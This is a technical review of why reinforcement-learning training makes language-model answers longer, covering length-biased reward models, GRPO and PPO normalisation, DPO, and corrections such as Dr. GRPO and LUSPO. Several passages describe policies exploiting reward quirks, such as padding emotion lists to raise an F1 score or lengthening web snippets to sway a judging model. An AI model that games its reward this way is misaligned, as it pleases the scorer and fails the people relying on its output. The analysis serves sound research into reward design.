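Optimisation can magnify a modest preference for longer answers in the data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in three preference datasets. A crude reward model given only which of two answers is longer would fit the 55.7% dataset best by scoring the longer answer higher by $\log(0.557/0.443)\approx0.23$. With a KL penalty of strength 0.04, which Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's odds by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or roughly 300. Real reward models also use content, and short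 runs don't reach the optimum, but the example shows how answers can grow far beyond the length gap in the data.

Some training pairs are also much easier to learn than others. Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's margin, the preferred answer's score minus the other's, over several passes of reward-model training. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from those pairs. Where the margin was large in either direction, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training. Their direct test gave only partial support, since training on low-confidence pairs alone reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to 0.31 on one dataset but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on another.

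### An early test of both sides

The same study tried to find out which part of the pipeline makes answers longer. It used three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions), Stack (100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, one prompted to be better and the other worse). All the models were versions of Llama-7B. After 150 to 200 steps of PPO, the average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

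Singhal and colleagues first asked how much of the gain in reward came from length. They sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the trained policy with the starting model inside each bucket:

$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{trained}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in that bucket, and $N$ is the total number of answers. On WebGPT, the length-independent gain was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

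The 2% figure is unreliable because few of the starting model's WebGPT answers were as long as the trained policy's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, but the gain was much smaller. The measure also can't show whether the reward caused the longer answers, since the reward would rise in the same way if the recipe lengthened answers by itself and the reward model happened to score long answers higher.

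Next, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

The length-only reward peaks when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each trained policy with its starting model. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT (58% for ordinary PPO), 59% on Stack (58% for PPO) and 64% on RLCD (63% for PPO). By this measure, the learned reward models added almost nothing beyond what rewarding length alone achieved. They may still have taught the policies something else, since two policies can win equally often for different reasons. The simulated annotators may also have had a length bias.

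The last set of experiments changed one part of the pipeline at a time. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| *Changes during PPO* | | | |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Scores rescaled by running mean and deviation | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long outputs left out of updates | 127 | failed | failed |
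| Length penalty added to the score | failed | failed | 72 |
| *Changes to the reward model's training* | | | |
| Pairs balanced by length | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 | 244 | 97 |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues count the first four changes as interventions on PPO, but this report treats the length penalty and PPO's KL penalty as part of the reward. Leaving out long outputs clearly changes the recipe, and rescaling comes close to doing so.

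None of the four changes brought length back to the starting level. On Stack, they could hardly have shown much effect, because the limit was 256 tokens and most answers must have been at or near it. On WebGPT, the training limit was 156 tokens, but the policy averaged 230 in evaluation, where the limit was 256. The reward model never scored anything after the 156th token during training, so it can't have directly rewarded the last part of those answers. The policy had apparently learned not to stop, and it kept writing when the limit rose.

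Balancing the pairs had the clearest effect. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. The simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

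The other two datasets did not show the same result. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), and the policy still wrote longer answers than the starting model. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing, and the study gives no PPO result for it. Adding mismatched pairs, in which the reward model had to score an answer to the actual prompt above an answer to another prompt, weakened the correlation on all three datasets. But the policy's answers on RLCD still grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO, so a weaker correlation does not guarantee shorter answers.

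Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main source of the growth in answer length. Answers had grown longer under every change to PPO that trained successfully, the reward models' scores followed length closely, and only a change to the preference data had made answers shorter than they were at the start. A small experiment in their appendix supports this conclusion more directly. They trained a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to score shorter answers higher (a correlation of about −0.3), and their PPO recipe did not lengthen answers with that reward.

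The way PPO averages its loss over tokens, which is where length normalisation acts, may still have added to the growth in length, because the study never varied it. The study also did not repeat its runs to measure chance variation. It makes a good case that the reward made outputs longer, but a weaker case that the reward determined how much longer.

### Testing length with the content held fixed

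A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether longer answers score higher because they are better or just because they are longer. More recent studies therefore rewrite answers to change their length while keeping their meaning the same.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, selected 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce padded or trimmed versions with the same content. In 47% of the pairs, most of these rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. This selection probably makes the rate higher than it would be in ordinary data.

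They then trained a corrected reward model on pairs of matched length and ran PPO from the same starting model with each reward. On AlpacaEval's length count, answers averaged 2,061 for the starting model, 2,048 after training with the original reward and 1,118 after training with the corrected one. Changing the reward nearly halved the length, which is strong evidence that the reward matters. But the original reward did not lengthen answers, even though its scores rose steeply with length. A reward biased towards length therefore does not always produce longer answers, perhaps because the starting answers were already long or because PPO did not optimise the reward hard enough.

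The gain in quality is harder to interpret. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the corrected one, but both reward models scored about 50% on RewardBench, which is what random guessing would score on its preference pairs.

Other researchers have corrected reward models and then tested them only by using them to choose among sampled answers, which removes the effect of the training recipe. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* sampling chose shorter and better answers with its corrected reward model than with the ordinary one.

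Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared scores for concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored the wordy versions higher, but some state-of-the-art models scored them lower. The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction that removes the correlation between length and score across a pool of answers. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now scored longer answers lower on AlpacaEval, and all five scored them higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an investigator should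 also measure the bias among those answers.

### When a scoring program pays for length

A reward can favour long outputs even without a neural network. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions of the person in it. The reward was the field's official metric, which merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" into one emotion, then compares the predicted set with the correct set. The model trained with GRPO produced long lists full of redundant words.

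The metric is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted emotions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct emotions that the list contains):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Adding a synonym doesn't lower the score, because it is merged with a word already on the list. Adding a different emotion lowers precision if the guess is wrong, but it can still raise the expected score. Suppose the correct answer is a single emotion, and the model gives its best guess a 50% chance and its second guess 40%. Naming only the first gives an expected score of 0.5. Naming both includes the correct emotion 90% of the time, with a precision of one half and a recall of 1, so the expected score is $0.9\times\tfrac23=0.6$. In this simple case, adding a second word raises the expected score whenever that word is more than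 half as likely as the first. A perfect optimiser would therefore also write the longer list, so the reward can explain the extra length without the recipe.

Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by each of three penalties for lists longer than the correct one. All three stopped the overlong lists, and the benchmark score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. Repeated runs with the same penalty varied by a few tenths of a point, so the drop was close to the noise.

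### Does Group Relative Reward Rescaling isolate the reward?

The evidence is less clear for the chat runs of Li and colleagues. When they trained Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO, its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, the average was 1,178 and the score was slightly higher, at 92.8 against 90.6. The method multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

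$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|y_i|/\bar\ell}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a worthless answer gains nothing by being short. When Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty instead, the policy quickly shortened its answers and lost task reward at every strength they tried. They choose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training, as the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

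The runs with and without rescaling differ only in the reward, so rescaling shortened the answers. As with any length penalty, this does not show what had lengthened them. Li and colleagues did not train with the same reward under a different recipe, or with the same recipe under a reward known not to depend on length.

The recipe may have played a part, because a very small length penalty was enough to prevent nearly all the growth. For chat, their $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one. A likely reason this was enough is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. The S-shaped function in this reward pushes the scores of good answers towards 1, so the differences within a group may have become tiny.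 If so, the division would have magnified the effect of the penalty, and could also have magnified a faint preference for length in the reward model. Measuring the spread of scores within groups would test this.

Other runs suggest that the reward model alone was not enough to cause the growth in length. Weng and colleagues used the same reward model, and answers in their run grew only slightly. Lamparth and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO for 600 steps without a length penalty, and answers averaged just 204 tokens. These runs had different starting models and prompts, so they don't rule out the reward model as a cause.

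There is also evidence that answers can grow without GRPO's usual normalisations. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a policy to rewrite web snippets so that a language model compiling a search summary would favour them. The training used a variant of GRPO without length normalisation or division by the standard deviation, and had no KL penalty. When the experimenters removed the length term from the reward, the policy raised its score by making its snippets longer than the competing ones. This is one informal observation, but it points to a length bias in the judge.

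Best-of-*n* sampling from Qwen3-8B before reward training could show whether this reward model gives higher scores to the longer answers that Qwen3-8B already writes. That could settle much of the question without another training run.

### Growth without a reward model

Answers also grow under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any rollouts. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces the score with an "implicit reward":

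$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Lowering the loss makes preferred answers more likely, relative to the reference model, and rejected ones less likely.

Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their three datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT (230 with PPO), from 203 to 248 on Stack (257 with PPO), and from 59 to 68 on RLCD (94 with PPO). DPO has no advantages, no clipping and no sampling during training, so length can grow without any of them. The preference data are the obvious common factor. The amount of growth still depended heavily on the method. PPO added about twice as many tokens as DPO on WebGPT and almost four times as many on RLCD.

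In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the difference between preferred and rejected lengths looks too small to explain that growth. Answers were longer still with a smaller $\beta$, which weakens the pull towards the reference model.

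Park and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward going wrong on unfamiliar text. On answers from the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length, but on the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. They argue that the reward must have driven the growth, because the DPO policy is the optimum for its implicit reward. But the implicit reward is calculated from the trained policy, so it cannot be an independent cause. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. On text that the policy itself samples, each token adds a positive amount on average, so longer samples tend to have larger totals even if training introduced no preference for length.

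That sum may also bias the training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance. If this is right, DPO can lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to what people preferred. Running ordinary DPO on pairs balanced by length would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the preferences, since any remaining growth in length would point to the loss.

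Growth in answer length under DPO is therefore consistent with even a slight length bias in the data, but we can't infer the bias's strength from it. Park and colleagues removed most of the growth by adding a length term to the loss. At matched answer lengths, their models won up to 20% more comparisons on the dialogue data than ordinary DPO models, which means much of the extra text was unnecessary.

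### When longer answers are better

People may prefer long answers because they contain more information. In one example from Singhal and colleagues, a model is asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long explanation that was partly wrong. A reward model would be right to score the second answer higher, but training on many such judgements would still encourage padding.

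The length-only experiments also suggest that the judges responded to more than token counts. On RLCD, the policy trained with a KL penalty averaged 98 tokens and won 64% of its comparisons with the starting model. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 117 tokens and a 52% win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so a policy that has to write more learns to be more descriptive.

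Penalising length can also remove useful content. Lamparth and colleagues added length penalties of increasing strength to their GRPO runs, repeating each four times. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers attribute this to optimisation shifting from length to confident wording, which the reward model also scores highly. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning or caveats that had helped. In either case, the original reward's preference for longer answers was not purely a bias.

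The most useful test is whether training can reach the same quality with less text. In the Qwen3-8B runs, the rescaled policy wrote half as much as the standard one and still scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard-Auto, although that judge's scores were not corrected for length. Li and colleagues found the same with their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, where rescaling reached 94.0% accuracy with 1,764 tokens, about a third of what standard GRPO used for slightly lower accuracy. Standard GRPO had lengthened answers on this benchmark even though a program checked them and the reward gave no credit for extra tokens.

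## How can training lengthen outputs when the reward ignores length?

A reward of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one does not depend on length, but training on it can still make answers longer. Longer answers may be correct more often, so training favours them, or the recipe may turn equal scores into unequal updates, depending on length. The best-studied example of the second effect is length normalisation, which divides each response's loss by its number of tokens.

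### How one division reverses the pressure on length

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt. Two are correct and have 300 tokens each, and two are wrong and have 100 and 800 tokens. The mean length is 375 tokens. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the gradient for this group is therefore

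$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on every token of response $i$. GRPO divides by the response's own length, so $w_i=\hat A_i/|o_i|$. If all tokens count equally, $w_i=\hat A_i/c$ for some constant $c$.

To find the effect on length, treat each response as one choice, and suppose that these four are the only possible responses and are equally likely. A small gradient step then changes the log-probability of response $i$ in proportion to $w_i-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight. The mean length changes in proportion to

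$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|\,(w_i-\bar w)=\operatorname{Cov}(|o|,w)$$

With equal weight per token and $c=1$, this covariance is $(300+300-100-800)/4=-75$. Setting $c$ to the mean length of 375 puts it on the same scale as GRPO's and gives −0.20. Under GRPO, each product $|o_i|w_i$ is simply the advantage, and the advantages average to zero, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(|o|,\tfrac{\hat A}{|o|}\right)=-375\times\frac14\left(\frac1{300}+\frac1{300}-\frac1{100}-\frac1{800}\right)\approx+0.43$$

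For the same answers with the same scores, one rule pushes the mean length down and the other pushes it up. The weights in this table are multiplied by 375 to make them easier to compare.

| | Equal weight per token | Each response divided by its own length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens (both) | +1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −3.75 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −1 | −0.47 |
| **Pressure on mean length** | **−0.20** | **+0.43** |

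GRPO divides by answer length, so it penalises each token of the short wrong answer eight times as hard as each token of the long one. The short wrong answer loses probability, nearly all of it to the 300-token correct answers. The long wrong answer loses only about 1% as much. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe this bias, which favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones.

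The end tokens show the same effect. Each response has exactly one, with weight $w_i$. Under equal weighting, the four weights add up to zero. Under GRPO they add up to about −0.005, so the update discourages stopping overall.

This calculation is a first-order estimate. It assumes no clipping, which is accurate only for the first update on a batch, and it treats four samples as the whole policy. In a real model, probability can also move to unsampled answers, and a change learned on one prompt affects answers to other prompts.

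### When the effect cancels out

Length normalisation has no first-order effect on mean length if length and score are independent. Suppose the correct answers are 100 and 800 tokens long, and so are the wrong ones. The covariance is then zero under both rules. GRPO's division still makes correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer, but the two changes cancel in the average.

They cancel because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group. If clipping or filtering reduces the total weight of the wrong answers to a fraction $f$ of its normal value, and half the answers are correct, the pressure becomes

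$$\operatorname{Cov}(|o|,w)=\frac{1-f}{2}\left(1-\mathbb E\big[|o|\big]\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1{|o|}\right]\right)$$

The product of the two averages is at least 1 and grows as lengths become more varied; here it is about 2.5. Halving the weight of the wrong answers gives a pressure of −0.38, and removing them gives −0.77. Training on the wrong answers alone gives +0.77. With equal weight per token, all three pressures are zero, because the weight no longer depends on length.

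There is some evidence that lowering the probability of wrong answers makes them longer. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. The same happened with a simpler method that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones. When the researchers trained on correct answers only, correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length. But that model solved 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO, so the two models' wrong answers came from different sets of puzzles. If GRPO failed only on the hardest puzzles, their difficulty may explain some of the extra length.

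Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, offer indirect evidence. They computed GRPO's advantages as usual, then removed either the correct or the wrong answers before the update. Limiting output to 8,192 tokens in evaluation lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by 3.9 points when it had trained only on wrong answers, and by 1.3 points when it had trained only on correct ones. This suggests that the model trained on wrong answers wrote longer answers, though the limit could also have cut off more of its answers that were about to succeed.

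When correct answers tend to be shorter, both rules push length down, and GRPO's division can make the push stronger. For one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 800, the pressure is −0.78 with equal weights, scaled by the mean length as before, and −1.97 with GRPO's division. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes this problem in a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, so GRPO's division pushed the model towards listing too few objects. The developers replaced the response length with a constant, which removes the extra push, but training still favours shorter lists because longer ones score lower.

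If output length correlates with reward, training can change length even when the reward ignores it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. With a log-probability reward, reasoning became shorter early in training. Its length later recovered on tasks with checkable answers, but on other tasks it fell to about 10 tokens and stayed there. The paper suggests that an initial negative correlation between reasoning length and reward caused the drop. That correlation was absent when the reward used plain probabilities.

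### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides the loss by a fixed constant, such as the token limit, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition problems from MATH, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Both runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow excessively. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also substantially shorter than GRPO's on five mathematics benchmarks, and the researchers report that accuracy held up.

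This is good evidence that the recipe caused part of the growth, because the reward was the same in both runs. It doesn't show how much came from length normalisation, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which could also affect length. A run that changed only the length divisor would separate the two effects.

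The researchers repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on mathematical text. GRPO again raised accuracy and length together, and Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length. They warn that the GRPO curve alone could have suggested that the model was learning to reason at length.

Five open-source PPO codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) had the same length normalisation as GRPO, and therefore the same bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. Two of the codebases came from projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growing answers with PPO. Growing answers under PPO are therefore evidence against the length-normalisation explanation only if someone has checked that the code doesn't have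 this normalisation.

### When the same correction lengthens answers

The same correction had the opposite effect in Liu, Yin and colleagues' 2026 study of *GSPO*, or Group Sequence Policy Optimization. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new policies on whole responses instead of single tokens:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

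When this ratio leaves the allowed range in the direction the advantage favours, the whole response stops contributing to the update. The exponent also puts a factor of $1/|o_i|$ into the gradient, so GSPO has the same length normalisation as GRPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues think the bias is minor in GRPO because correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to each step. This agrees with the cancellation above. They expect a stronger effect in GSPO because clipping whole responses removes far more tokens, and because their clipping range removes wrong answers more often than correct ones. They allowed the ratio to rise by 0.0025 but to fall by only 0.002, so wrong answers reached their limit sooner. The remaining update came mostly from correct answers, among which length normalisation favours short ones. This corresponds to $f<1$ in the formula above.

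Their experiments fit this account. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with both algorithms, changing only the loss. Answer length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. The researchers then multiplied each response's loss by its length to cancel the factor of $1/|o_i|$. Answer length stayed stable with this method, which they called Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO).

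On two text-only models, the correction produced longer answers and higher accuracy.

| Model | Algorithm | Mean length in tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Both algorithms used the same reward, which included a format bonus and a penalty for answers near the token limit, so the longer answers under LUSPO came from the change in the recipe. Removing a push towards short answers may have let the policy learn longer reasoning that earned more reward, so the result doesn't show that LUSPO itself favours length.

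Removing length normalisation restrained growth in Liu, Chen and colleagues' runs but allowed more growth in the GSPO runs, so the name of a correction does not reliably predict its effect. The direction of the effect depends on which answers are longer and on how much weight correct and wrong answers keep after clipping. Counting the clipped tokens from correct and wrong answers separately would directly test the explanation for GSPO.

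### PPO and the penalty for stopping

PPO can also lengthen wrong answers through its advantage estimates, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. PPO's value function $V$ predicts the final score from the text written so far. Most trainers combine its predictions by generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

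Here $\delta_t$ is the change in the expected score at token $t$, plus any reward received there. The parameter $\lambda$, often set to 0.95, gives later changes less weight.

Suppose the reward arrives only at the end, and the value function's predictions hardly change before then. The advantage of each token depends almost entirely on the final surprise, $R$, which is the reward minus the last prediction. A token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of $\lambda^kR$. At $\lambda=0.95$, a token 14 places back gets about half of $R$, and one 100 places back gets less than 1%. Over a long response of $T$ tokens, these advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, whatever its length. The average is therefore

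$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\hat A_t\approx\frac{R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

A wrong answer with $R=-0.5$ has an average advantage of −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

Their argument compares the size of the loss for answers of different lengths, but training changes length only by adjusting the probability of each token. The penalty for a wrong answer falls almost entirely on its last few dozen tokens, including the token that ended it, so the policy becomes less likely to stop there.

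The effect also depends on an inaccurate value function. If every answer to a prompt scores −0.5, a perfect value function predicts −0.5 throughout, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Fatemi and colleagues argue that in practice the predictions start near zero, and a penalty on changing them too quickly keeps them from reaching the true score. If so, the effect comes from how the value function is trained rather than from the negative reward.

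To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer scored −0.5, yet answers grew longer as the loss fell. This growth is more informative than the close relation between loss and length, because a constant reward can't favour any length. The researchers take the relation as direct evidence that minimising the loss caused the growth, but it is weak evidence, since the formula above implies that the average loss would shrink if answers grew for any reason.

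GRPO behaved differently with the same model on four olympiad problems. All the answers scored zero, so the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained in the loss. The researchers report that the model was soon writing fewer than 80 tokens, although their plot shows the shortest response, not the average. The reward carried no information in either run, but length rose with one recipe and fell with the other. The experiments are small, but this contrast is one of the clearest signs that the recipe alone can lengthen or shorten outputs.

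Setting $\lambda$ to 1 spreads the final surprise evenly over the response and removes this cause of longer outputs. Fatemi and colleagues advise against this setting because errors in the value function then add up in proportion to response length and make training slow or unstable.

### A second phase on solvable problems

If training on unsolved problems makes answers longer, training on problems the model sometimes solves should make answers shorter. Fatemi and colleagues tested this with three sets of four problems from AIME 2024. The model's initial success rate averaged 37.5% on the easiest set and 16% on the hardest. On every set, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, with both PPO and GRPO.

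They then gave two distilled reasoning models a second phase of PPO on only eight problems from MATH. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, regardless of length. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Model | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6,848 | 3,119 | 57.0% | 58.4% |
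| 7 billion parameters | 5,249 | 3,149 | 71.6% | 72.1% |

Output length fell by 54% for one model and 40% for the other. For both models, the average accuracy combines slightly lower scores on all three mathematics benchmarks with much higher scores on a set of multiple-choice science questions. On MATH500, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The researchers chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, so the trade-off looks somewhat better than it would at an arbitrary training step.

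The second phase shows that training without a length penalty can make answers much shorter, but not that PPO's advantage estimates were responsible. Before this phase, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Part of that gap comes from hard problems, but if correct answers were also shorter for the same problem, an unbiased recipe would have shortened answers too.

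Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of GRPO. They object that dividing by length does not simply shrink the loss, because a longer response also adds terms to the sum. That is true, but the weight on each token, which determines the gradient, still falls with length. Fatemi and colleagues rely on this per-token weight in their own proof that GRPO reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more strongly. The two groups agree on the direction of the effect and disagree mainly about how to explain it.

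### Which averaging rule should a trainer use?

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares GRPO's averaging within each response with dividing by the total number of tokens, the method used by the GRPO variant DAPO. This comparison is cleaner than the one between GRPO and Dr. GRPO because both kinds of run divided advantages by the standard deviation and made only one update per batch, so clipping had little effect.

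The result depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response made wrong answers much longer than correct ones and gave lower accuracy than DAPO's rule. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the two rules reached similar accuracy. A third algorithm that also normalised by response length had the same problems with the base model but not with the distilled one, which is evidence that the normalisation caused them.

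The paper attributes the difference to how much lengths varied among answers to the same prompt, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). During the first ten steps, the coefficient was 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the distilled one. If lengths follow a log-normal distribution, as such data often do, the bracket in the formula for unbalanced groups equals minus the square of this coefficient. The base model would then be about six times as sensitive to an imbalance between correct and wrong answers (1.21 against 0.20). Such large differences in models' initial spread of lengths help to explain why some claim the bias is serious and others claim it is minor.

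Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that equal weight per token has its own drawback, because the side with more tokens dominates the update. In the worked group, the wrong answers contain 900 tokens and the correct ones 600, so the penalties summed over tokens outweigh the rewards by 1.5 to 1. Their alternative averages over the tokens of the correct answers and those of the wrong answers separately, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses on each side. For the worked group, this gives a pressure of −0.21 on mean length, almost the same as with equal weight per token.

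They compared the three rules on two models and two training sets, with all other settings the same. The figures are average accuracy over six benchmarks at the last training step.

| Training set and model | Within each response | Equal weight per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
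| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Neither standard rule was consistently better, and most differences were small. Huang and colleagues find that equal weights help when lengths vary widely, because averaging within each response suppresses long answers too much. Equal weights do worse when correct and wrong answers have very different lengths.

Noise is another reason to give long responses less weight. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, and confirms this with 128 answers to one mathematics question. Under the paper's assumptions, equal weighting would make the update for the group in the worked example about 30% noisier, relative to the update's size, than GRPO's. The paper proposes weights that are inversely proportional to length within each group and add up to a constant. DAPO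 with these weights took 375 steps to reach the Countdown accuracy that DAPO alone reached at step 1,000.

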